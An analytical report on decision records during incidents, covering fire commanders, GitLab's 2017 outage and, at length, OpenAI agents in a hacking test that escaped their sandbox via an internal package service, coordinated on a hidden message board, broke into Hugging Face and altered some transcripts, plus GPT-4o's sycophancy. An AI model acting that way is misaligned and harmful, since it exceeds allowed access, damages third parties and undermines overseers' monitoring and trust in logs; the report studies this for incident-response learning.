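At 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander first assessed the scene and then went straight to action. Commanders averaged about 41 spells of assessment and 17 of action per incident, but fewer than six of planning. They also rarely showed signs of anticipating how the situation would develop. Time pressure doesn't seem to explain this, because the pattern was the same at low-risk incidents where nobody was in a hurry. However, there were only 9 to 13 incidents of each type.

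The researchers did not assess how good the commanders' decisions were, so the findings don't show that they decided badly. An experienced commander may recognise a type of fire and know what to do without comparing options. The commanders may also have done some planning silently or too quickly for it to show up on film.

Cohen-Hatton and colleagues compared the footage with the manual, not with reports that the commanders wrote unaided, so the study can't show how much such reports distort what happened. But it points to a danger with forms. A commander who has acted on recognition and then meets a box labelled "options", as on the UK emergency services' joint form, will have to think of some, and the completed form will look like a record of deliberation.

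The evidence is mixed on whether people describe themselves as more deliberate than they are. The paper cites Scandinavian research in which commanders at real incidents mostly reacted by habit, while 28 commanders interviewed about hypothetical incidents seemed to deliberate more. In the 1980s, however, Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed American fire commanders about past incidents and concluded that the commanders had not compared options, which the helmet cameras later confirmed in Britain. People can apparently describe a quick decision honestly if asked about a particular fire rather than about how they decide in general.

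According to Cardiff University's *Meet our innovators* (2018), the research led to changes in national guidance on incident command, and some fire services have adopted helmet cameras for training. An on-call responder at an AI developer who has seen the same alarm twice in a week may decide the same way the commanders did. The accurate entry would then be "looks like Tuesday's alarm, letting it run". That is less impressive than a list of options, but a reviewer would learn that the responder hadn't considered any.

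### The GitLab outage

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and work on their code. On 31 January 2017, one of its engineers accidentally deleted most of the site's main database. Unusually, the company announced on its status account, "We accidentally deleted production data and might have to restore from backup" (quoted in InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com*, 2017), and linked to the notes that staff were keeping as they worked. On 1 February, with the recovery still under way, GitLab (2017) summarised the events in a blog post. It published its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) nine days later.

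The site kept its data on a primary server and a copy on a secondary one. That evening the database became overloaded, and at about 22:00 UTC the copying stopped. According to the first post, staff emptied the secondary to copy everything again, but it failed to connect. The engineer, identified in the post as "team-member-1", raised one limit on connections. The database then failed to restart, so he lowered another limit from 8,000 to 2,000, though 8,000 had worked for almost a year. After that the copying tool hung.

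He had said earlier that he was about to stop for the night. Instead he guessed that an empty directory was blocking the tool, and deleted the directory. A second or two later he noticed that he had run the command on the primary server. By the time he stopped it, about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained.

The table compares the first post with the postmortem on five points. The postmortem's sentence about the deletion and its explanation of the overload come from BYU's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*, a short digest of the postmortem.

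| Point | Post of 1 February | Postmortem of 10 February |
|---|---|---|
| Why the engineer deleted the directory | He guessed that its presence was blocking the copying tool | He was trying to restore the copying, "errantly thinking" he was on the secondary server |
| What overloaded the database | Spammers, and one account that 47,000 internet addresses were using | Spam, an automated maintenance script, or both |
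| Why the backups were useless | A version mismatch "may be" the reason, and one engineer can't find where the daily backups are stored | The list of repairs includes proper database snapshots |
| What users lost | Six hours of data, up to 23:25 | Changes up to midnight, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts |
| Tone | "frustration begins to kick in"; the copying procedure is "super fragile" | "a major service outage"; "accidental removal of data" |

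The first row shows most clearly what a summary loses. Both versions record that the engineer was trying to restore the copying and was on the wrong server, but the postmortem's sentence leaves out his guess about the empty directory, which was why he thought a deletion would help. The guess was probably wrong too. Another engineer pointed out that the tool can wait silently for up to ten minutes, which makes people think it is stuck. A company that knows about the guess as well as the wrong server can make the tool display a message while it waits, in addition to making its servers easier to tell apart.

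The postmortem does better in the second and fourth rows. On the night, staff blocked the spammers' addresses and removed their accounts, along with the account that 47,000 addresses were using. The first post doesn't mention the maintenance script, and staff could not yet count what users had lost. The postmortem is also much longer, with an estimated reading time of 20 minutes compared with five for the first post. A later account may contain more facts than the early one and still leave out some of what people were thinking at the time.

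Tiredness is a harder case. It was prominent in the first post, and InfoQ put "fatigue" first in its headline. In *The benefits of transparency*, an interviewer for the magazine Increment remarked to GitLab that the postmortem's follow-up tasks were all technical, with no changes to how the company organised its work. One such change would have been a rule that a tired engineer hands over to a colleague. GitLab may have considered this and reasonably decided that better backups mattered more, but the list of tasks doesn't show whether it did.

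The first post also contains some hindsight. Someone wrote it after the deletion, and its remark about the silent wait was already a lesson learned. GitLab's staff had not planned to work in public. They told Increment that it "happened organically" and that they had since made shared live notes part of their procedure for major incidents.

### Patrick Vallance's evening notes

Patrick Vallance was the UK government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic. Late most evenings, he spent a few minutes writing down thoughts from the day to protect his mental health. The official inquiry into the pandemic asked for documents, and in July 2023 he handed over the notes in full. They record a senior adviser's view of government decisions before anyone knew how the pandemic would end, though he never meant them to be a decision log.

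In November 2023 Vallance told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that his notes were "instant thoughts", which he had put in a drawer and never edited. Some still seemed sensible to him. In other cases, he had written one thing and then, two days later, "I don't agree with myself on that", often about how somebody had behaved. When the notes quoted people in meetings, the inquiry's lawyer had to ask whether he had written the words down on the spot or remembered them that night.

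A good log preserves reversals, such as Vallance disagreeing with himself two days later, but a reader will only notice them if the two entries stay together. By the time Vallance testified, the inquiry had already put about 25 extracts to other witnesses, according to the BBC (2023). One described the prime minister, Boris Johnson, as looking "broken", with his head in his hands. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Ruling on an application made on behalf of Sir Patrick Vallance* (2023) then limited publication to the extracts used in evidence, partly to protect Vallance's privacy. The inquiry had the full notes, but the public got a selection in which a remark can appear without the correction that followed it.

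Vallance also produced two retrospective accounts: a witness statement of more than 200 pages, and a technical report that he and other senior medical and scientific advisers published in December 2022 for their successors. The report sets out what a future adviser should prepare and what they should look at when the next pandemic comes. Nobody could have assembled it from his notebooks, but it doesn't record what he thought of a particular meeting that same evening, which he may no longer have remembered.

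### What records made at the time get wrong

The anaesthesia charts had the most gaps when the anaesthetists were busiest, and a log written by an overworked responder will probably have the same fault. A blank half-hour may mean that nothing happened or that the responder was too busy to write.

Records made at the time often miss the beginning too. The Hospitalist explains that the official start of a cardiac arrest in a hospital is usually when the note-taker arrives and writes down the first treatment. The record leaves out the delay before that, so the team looks faster than it was. In the invented case of 3 March, the alarm went off at 01:41, but the first entry is from 02:00. Unless the responder reconstructs those nineteen minutes, the log will omit any delay in answering the alarm.

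Even timestamps supplied by a device can be wrong. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* describes a survey of more than 1,700 clocks and 1,300 medical devices at four hospitals, in which inaccurate time was pervasive. If two devices disagree by three minutes, an investigator who combines their records may put an effect before its cause.

People who write during an incident also can't name a cause that nobody has thought of yet. GitLab's first post mentions spammers and one overused account but not the maintenance script, and the first detective in the park case recorded a murder. Someone who read only those early records would miss the script and believe there had been a murder. The writer's confidence wouldn't help them spot the mistake, because a wrong theory can feel as certain at the time as a right one.

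What people record can also depend on who they expect will read it. Metz (2001), in *Legal Implications of Automated Records*, a letter to a patient safety newsletter, noted that the anaesthesia chart is a legal document that can help to prove malpractice. An anaesthetist who writes down one blood pressure every five minutes can choose which reading to record. This may explain some of the smoothing that Reich and colleagues found, though Metz offered no measurements. GitLab's staff knew that strangers were following the incident, and GitLab (2017) later confirmed that it had called the engineer "team-member-1" in its public messages. Vallance expected no readers, which probably made him franker, but it also meant that he had no reason to be fair to the people he described.

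Finally, a record has to survive. *Primary Response*, a handbook chapter on investigating incidents, mentions aircraft whose flight recorders stored data on a loop of tape. In several incidents nobody switched the recorder off after landing, so it recorded over the important part of the flight.

### Which record to trust on which question

A record made at the time is a better source than a later account for what people believed, which options they saw and how sure they were. GitLab could later establish what the copying tool had been doing, but it could not have learned from the servers what the engineer thought the tool was doing.

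Later accounts are better than decision logs for establishing causes, the extent of the damage and what to repair, because these depend on evidence that takes days to collect, such as the count of lost projects or the discovery of the maintenance script. An automatic record is better than either for the order and timing of events, provided somebody has checked the clocks. It is also the best guide to how often something happens, as the 416 unreported incidents in Sanborn's study show.

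None of these helps much with reasons that nobody had time to write down. The fire researchers' method of showing people the recording within a day and asking them to talk through it looks the most promising for those. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which helmet-camera footage helped fire officers remember simulated incidents more completely. At an AI developer, the system log and chat messages could replace the footage. The answers would still be recollections, and an investigator would need to label them as such, especially if the person already knew the outcome.

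Records sometimes contradict each other, and both versions are worth keeping even when one turned out to be wrong. Suppose the entry of 3 March mentions requests to one outside address, but the system log shows that the agent had contacted two by 02:00. The log is right about what the agent did, but the entry is still an accurate record of what the responder knew. If the responder had known about the second address, their own rule would have required them to stop the run. An investigator who has both versions will ask why the alarm screen displayed only one address. If somebody had changed the entry to match the log, the investigator would conclude that the responder had ignored the rule.

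## What do the reports on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident say about the decisions people made?

OpenAI's fullest account of the break-in at Hugging Face is a 38-page technical report published on 26 August 2026. The report reconstructs what OpenAI's AI agents did, often to the minute, but mentions what the company's staff did mostly in passing. At least five times, people at the company made a choice that may have affected what happened next. The report usually gives the choice and the date but not the reasons. It doesn't mention any rejected options or disagreement among staff for any of the five choices.

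The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computers without a direct internet connection. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally, and they misused it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that were stuck on the test broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

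### Five decisions

| Date | What people did | Reasons in the report | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | None, and no mention of what the team did next | "An internal team" |
| 27 June | On-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop | None | Unstated: on-call staff only advised |
| 5–7 July | Staff rebuilt Artifactory after an outage, and cyber evaluations resumed | For the rebuild, the weaknesses it closed. For the restart, none | Responders handled the rebuild. Unstated for the restart |
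| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer | To find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Unstated |
| 19–20 July | Staff stopped the test, linked it to the attack and told Hugging Face | The evidence for the link | Responders stopped the test. Unstated for the rest |

The late-May observation may have been the most important of the five, but it takes up one sentence, and a reader can't tell whether the team thought the behaviour harmless, reported it to somebody who did nothing, or never discussed it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to it, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June that could read the messages earlier models had left. This was apparently the model that later drove most of the attack.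 Somebody started that training run about two weeks after the team's observation, with the message board still in place. The technical report doesn't include the date of the run or whether the people who started it had heard what the team saw.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. On-call staff then "advised" that stopping the run was not required. The word implies that somebody else had the final say, but OpenAI doesn't mention such a person. News reports lost this ambiguity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says on-call staff "determined" that the test could go on, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says they "decided"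 it.

Several reasons could explain the advice. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so the scanning may have looked normal. Staff may have trusted the sandbox to hold, or seen too many similar alarms. They may also have doubted that they had the authority to stop another team's experiment. Each reason would call for a different remedy, such as defining what is out of bounds in a hacking test, checking the sandbox, reducing false alarms or clarifying who can stop an experiment. To avoid the same mistake, other AI developers would need to know which reasons applied.

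The report also leaves unclear what responders knew on 27 June. OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the existence of the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Responders may have recognised the message board on 27 June and failed to tell their leaders for eight days. Or they may have seen only odd traffic through Artifactory and failed to recognise what it was, in which case OpenAI supplied the phrase "improvised message board" when it wrote the report two months later. An entry written on 27 June would show which of these happened.

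Artifactory crashed late on 4 July under load from the agents' activity. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC the next day, after finding signs that agents had gained administrator control, and had a rebuilt version online less than five and a half hours later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, says the message board was cleared as a "side effect" of the rebuild. Willison's chronology lists deleting the messages among OpenAI's responses to the outage. It would be useful to know whether the people who wiped the board knew what it was.

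Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The report explains which credentials staff removed and which routes they blocked, but it covers the restart in a single sentence that doesn't give the conditions for restarting or say who approved it. The decision may still have been reasonable. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory had failed, and if staff saw this, it would have been an encouraging sign. The report lists the attempts but doesn't connect them to the restart.

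Restarting the test may have mattered more than the advice of 27 June, which news reports picked out. The test had stopped by early July anyway, and after it resumed, the agents got out through a different weakness. Stopping on 27 June would therefore have helped only if the pause had led staff to understand what the agents were doing. It might have, because agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June and responders did not discover this until 5 July.

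On 17 July, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Hugging Face had announced the day before that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI's own agents were responsible. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone at OpenAI yet knew its agents had been online since 8 July, and many other Hugging Face users run AI agents, so the attacker could have seemed to be someone else's. But less than two weeks earlier, responders had discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over one of OpenAI's servers. The report doesn't say whether somebody mentioned this and colleagues dismissed it, or whether nobody made the connection.

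On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI says this was "shortly after" responders investigated the alarm. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to a group of research computers. As in the invented case of 3 March, a reader can't tell how much of that time responders spent finding the source and how much they spent deciding what to do. The report also doesn't explain why staff stopped the test this time, when on-call staff had advised against stopping it three weeks before. Plausible explanations are that the signs were more serious on 19 July and that staff had already been through the July outage.

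The discovery of 20 July is the best documented of the five, and the reports show what people knew and why they reached their conclusion. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack on its systems, and its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's server.

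The reports are less clear about the shutdown of the main model. Work using its family of models was "reported shut down" by 23 July, but OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found another version from the same family to shut down. The first shutdown may have been incomplete, or the later steps may have covered different work.

### Sixty-nine key events

The technical report ends with a 69-row table of "key technical events." Sixty-three rows record something the agents did or tried to do. Four record something people did, one records the automatic alarm of 19 July, and one records the deletion of some agent-created resources without identifying who deleted them.

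The table has four rows about human actions: responders opened the security incident on 5 July, brought the rebuilt Artifactory online on 6 July, began stopping the test on 19 July, and deleted an administrator account early on 20 July. The table omits the late-May observation, the advice of 27 June, the restart of 7 July and the message to Hugging Face on 17 July. It also omits the discovery of the link, because it ends just before that point.

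OpenAI called the events in the table technical, so nobody should expect it to include a debate among managers. Rows about agents' actions are also much easier to write because computers record those actions automatically. But a hurried reader will rely on the table, and would conclude from it that people first noticed something wrong on 5 July. According to the report's text, a team had noticed about five weeks earlier.

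### How the account changed

OpenAI described the incident publicly several times in July and August. Its later accounts gave earlier dates for both the first agent activity and the first sign that staff had noticed anything.

| Account | Earliest agent activity | Earliest sign that staff noticed |
|---|---|---|
| First post, 21 July | No date | No date |
| Updates to that post, 28 and 29 July | No date | No date |
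| Black Hat talk, 5 August, as Willison summarised it | 8 May | The outage of 4 July |
| Technical report, 26 August | 20 April | Late May |

In the first post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". This fits the alarm of 19 July but leaves out Hugging Face's part in connecting that activity with the attack. The post explains why OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off but doesn't mention the late-May observation, the advice of 27 June or the restart of 7 July. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack.

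In its update of 28 July, OpenAI clarified that the more capable of the two models involved, which its first post had called "pre-release", was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that agents had used accounts on four other services. A day later, OpenAI added that outside organisations were helping to investigate. Fortune (2026) noted on 29 July that the company was promising more of its side of the story in the coming weeks.

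OpenAI left the original wording in place below the dated updates, so readers can compare them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends this practice, arguing that a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew, what changed and why. Emergency services follow the same principle when they strike out a mistake in a log with a single line.

The August documents are harder to compare with what came before, because OpenAI didn't mark which facts were new. The late-May observation is missing from Willison's chronology of the talk but appears in the report three weeks later. Willison or the speakers may have left it out, or OpenAI may have learned of it only in those three weeks. The earliest date, when an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory, is 20 April, which is easy to miss because it appears only in the table of key events. The report's narrative starts on 8 May,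 and the blog post's timeline starts on 12 May.

### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI worded its main criticism of itself differently in two documents it published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that the same signals "should have triggered" one.

"Could have" only means that something was possible, which is hard to dispute, whereas "should have" is a judgement that people fell short, and "with the benefit of hindsight" is an odd way to introduce that judgement. The blog post also goes further than the report in another sentence, which says that weaknesses in how OpenAI responded to early warnings and passed them on were a contributing cause.

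Readers got different impressions depending on which version they saw. Fortune (2026), in its article on the technical report, quoted "could have". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, quoted "should have" and attributed it to the report. Some headlines went further than either version. The Next Web's headline claimed the signals could have prevented the breach, and Metz and Stone's, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, was similar. OpenAI wrote only of an earlier response, and whether that would have prevented the attack depends on what staff would have done with the extra time.

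OpenAI doesn't list the signals it means. The obvious candidates are the late-May observation, which the blog post mentions in the same sentence, and the alarm of 27 June. "Should have" may be right about only one of them. A team that sees agents reaching the internet in an experiment that forbids it should tell someone, whatever happens afterwards, because a rule has been broken. Responders who see hacking activity during a hacking test have a harder decision. OpenAI's sentence covers both groups, and no published record shows what either group knew.

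### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI now runs software that reads its agents' written reasoning and actions, looks for signs of misbehaviour and alerts staff. The company also claims in both documents that, if this software had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with the new monitors in place, Business Today reported. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reproduces OpenAI's announcement of the result, dated 29 October.

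It is unclear which event OpenAI counted from to get "more than 30 hours," so a reader who wants to check the claim has to guess. The first internet access in the table after the rebuild was at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server, at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after that access would have given OpenAI three days' warning. OpenAI probably counted from a later escape, on the night of 9 July, that the report also describes. The claim is true for either event.

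A replay is also an easier test than a new incident. For its investigation, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. If the monitors in the replay included those improvements, the replay tested them on the case they had been adjusted to detect. OpenAI's announcement also gives no figure for false alarms, and a monitor that raised them constantly would have caught the July agents too. The September incident, in which the monitors flagged a model's internet access within 15 minutes, is better evidence because nobody knew about it in advance. RBC-Ukraine also reports that researchers from two outside organisations spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found a number of vulnerabilities.

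The larger problem with the claim is that an alert may not lead anyone to stop a test. On 27 June, a monitoring tool worked and responders investigated promptly, but the run continued. Paging someone on 9 July would have prevented the break-in only if that person had then stopped the test, and a replay can't show whether they would have.

OpenAI says it turned off the filters that stop a model from attempting dangerous hacking because they would have prevented it from measuring what the model could do. That reason doesn't apply to monitors, which only watch the model. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs before July, but its blog post acknowledges that they did not run on these tests and doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that reading the reasoning of thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power.

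### The agents' reasons and the staff's reasons

OpenAI also invited researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The researchers published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents thought and did. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

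The researchers quote the agents' reasoning at length, and it contains much of what a decision log is supposed to preserve, including doubts, reversals, the reasons for them and dissent. OpenAI's blog post has further examples. One agent recognised that an action against Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent wrongly treated this as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part and wrote that the activity was unethical. The reports give no comparable account of the reasoning of the people who advised on 27 June or approved the restart of 7 July.

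These records also changed the explanation of the attack. In July OpenAI wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that the agents seemed more interested in how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already worked out the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's August blog post also describes this belief, but still presents looking up solutions as a main cause. An agent's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acted, but without it investigators would probably have kept the simpler explanation. People outside OpenAI have no similar way to correct the account of what its staff were thinking.

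METR also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so even a system log needs an independent check.

The researchers didn't fill the gap in what is known about people's decisions because OpenAI's investigation process and the earlier events in training were outside their remit. They concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, and did not see OpenAI's report before it was published or set out to confirm its claims. The web version of Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the agreed scope as 26 June to 13 July, which includes the advice of 27 June. But nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later, and an agent's transcript wouldn't contain a conversation between two engineers anyway.

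Their work does reveal one more human decision. Further batches of agents started on 10 and 11 July, when others were already collecting Hugging Face credentials and then attacking its servers. Someone had launched or scheduled those batches, presumably without knowing what was going on. OpenAI's table of key events doesn't include them, although many of the new agents soon found the board.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning, "nor any OpenAI employee reasoning either". The complaint about the models is a little harsh, since the blog post quotes agents more than a dozen times, but neither document includes any reasoning from employees.

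OpenAI may have had good reasons to leave out its employees' thinking. It presented the document as a report on technical lessons, its outside lawyers were involved in the response, and an engineer who gave honest advice at a bad moment deserves some protection from strangers. But OpenAI could have described what employees thought without naming them. GitLab attributed the mistaken guess only to "team-member-1", and readers could still learn from it. Two sentences on what on-call staff believed on 27 June would have exposed nobody and helped other developers more than most of the 63 rows about agents.

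### What has OpenAI done since?

The plan in the technical report deals with decisions more directly than the history does. OpenAI promises to list the agent behaviours that staff must report upwards, set a response for each level of severity, and specify more precisely which teams must take part in a response. It is also building a tool that can halt a whole category of tests at once, which suggests that stopping ExploitGym in July was slow or awkward.

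The most concrete change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, responders found a real cause for the alarm but advised letting the run continue. Under the new rule, a real cause is a reason to pause, but the rule would have changed the outcome that day only if the alarm had counted as one of the most severe. OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds for severity.

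By November OpenAI had automated part of the decision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that if a research model reaches the internet, the system now automatically pauses the work as well as alerting staff. Another system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Employees can also propose incidents for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group handles disagreements about them. Automatic pauses shift more of the judgement to the people who set the triggers and those who approve a restart, and their reasons could also be recorded.

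In August OpenAI wrote that it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, including the practices that shaped its response before the attack. It does not appear to have published the results by 18 November 2026. In its post of that date, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes new safeguards and draws a technical lesson from the incident, that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. The reasons for the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July remain unpublished.

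Outsiders may learn some of this by other routes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, will have access to "intervention records", which might include why staff stepped in or held back. The article also covers a lawsuit that California filed in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI's published reports give too few of the reasons behind people's decisions to support or rebut that allegation.

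## What do AI developers disclose about their decisions to release, delay or withdraw a model?

Developers say more about their releases than about what on-call staff did during an incident. Customers want to know about new models, and the company usually publishes a system card for a major one as well. Developers still don't fully disclose who made the decision, what the alternative was and whether anyone objected.

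Four decisions from 2025 and 2026 show how much companies disclose. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners. In August OpenAI delayed its Astra model because of its hacking ability, then released it in September. Later that month the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

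The table compares the public explanations with seven items that a decision log would contain. The explanations for the first three decisions come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI explained the fourth decision mainly in an interview that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave to the Wall Street Journal and that other outlets then reported.

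| Item | GPT-4o update | Mythos Preview | Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of writing | 2 May 2025, four days after the rollback began | 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the restriction | 1 September 2026, two days before release | 28 September 2026, after the decision |
| Who decided | "We" | One official for the risk assessment, nobody named for the restriction | "We" | Nobody named |
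| Options | Launch or withhold | General release or partners only | Delay, then release with limits on hacking | Release or train further |
| Evidence against the choice | Testers felt that something was off | The model's value to defenders | Some attempts at misuse still succeed | The model was better at finishing tasks |
| Dissent | Unclear whether the testers opposed the launch | None described | None described | None reported |
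| Stated confidence | None | In words, for each main risk | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | None |
| Condition for reversal | None | None for wider release | General requirements for restarting training, none for withdrawing the model | None |

The companies disclose the most about evidence and the least about dissent. In the three cases with no recorded objection, readers can't tell whether everyone agreed or someone objected and nobody published it.

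### Why OpenAI released the GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful by itself. OpenAI's early assessment, in its post of 2 May, was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings had probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

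Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions. Experienced staff at OpenAI also chat with each new version, and some of them thought this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it.

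OpenAI describes choosing between withholding the update solely because of the testers' impressions and launching it despite them. It launched because the users who had tried the update responded well, and it now calls this "the wrong call". Companies rarely disclose this much of the case for an option they rejected.

It is harder to judge whether the decision was wrong given the evidence at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The testers' doubts about this one would have been weak evidence if they had expressed similar doubts about the successful updates, but a good reason to wait if they had never done so before. OpenAI's post doesn't include how often testers had raised such doubts. The lack of a sycophancy test is easier to criticise without hindsight, since OpenAI had already stated in writing that it didn't want sycophancy.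 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a similar point to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear to OpenAI that the model was not behaving as expected. That night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gives the times but does not say what made the problem "clear". In a log entry on the Thursday, staff could have specified how many complaints, or what kind, would lead them to roll the model back.

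### Two posts in four days

OpenAI had already published a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). In it, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The post doesn't mention the testers, the A/B test or the choice between launching and waiting. Readers would have thought a training method had gone wrong. They could learn only from the 2 May post that people at OpenAI had noticed something odd and launched anyway.

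Willison (2025) had criticised OpenAI's earlier post as "relatively thin" but compared the later one to a good outage postmortem. The earlier post omitted most of what a log would contain, including the reasoning, which the later post supplied. GitLab's early notes, by contrast, contained the engineer's guess, which the later summary dropped. The early accounts probably differ because GitLab's staff were writing notes for each other that strangers could also see, while OpenAI was writing an apology to 500 million weekly users.

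In the later post, OpenAI also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to block a launch over qualitative concerns even when the metrics looked good. Somebody has to give each approval, so these approvals may have produced internal records of who decided and why. OpenAI promised to tell users about its updates and their known limitations, but it didn't promise to publish the approvals.

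### What employees told reporters

Seven months later, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) described the same launch in the New York Times. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their article differs from OpenAI's posts on three points.

OpenAI wrote that users liked the ChatGPT update that staff called HH. Four employees told reporters that users were also more likely to return to it daily. By then the company treated the rate of return as an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure as a sign that people found ChatGPT useful, which is reasonable, but flattery can also bring people back. A reader would judge the launch differently depending on how much weight the people who approved it gave to the return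 rate.

The article also gives a stronger version of the testers' doubts. Three employees said the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had written that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both statements could be true if the team used the channel for a general discussion or opened it after the testing. The reporters mention the channel before they describe the launch decision, but they don't say when the team opened it. Slack records the time of each message, so OpenAI could settle the matter quickly.

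The third difference, which may have mattered most to users, concerns the version OpenAI restored. In its post of 29 April, OpenAI described that version as having "more balanced behavior". The article identifies it as GG, from late March, and reports that it was also too sycophantic. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had improved the model's mathematics, science and coding. The rollback was therefore a dilemma too, since there was a real case for restoring an older version, but neither company post mentions this. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, but they do not estimate how many of those crises an older version would have prevented.

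These interviews took place after users' families had sued OpenAI, and employees who knew about the harm may have remembered their early doubts as stronger than they were. The memory that HH "felt off" is well supported, because OpenAI reported it in nearly the same words a week after the launch. The evidence for the Slack channel and the rate of return is what employees said months later, though the company presumably has records of both.

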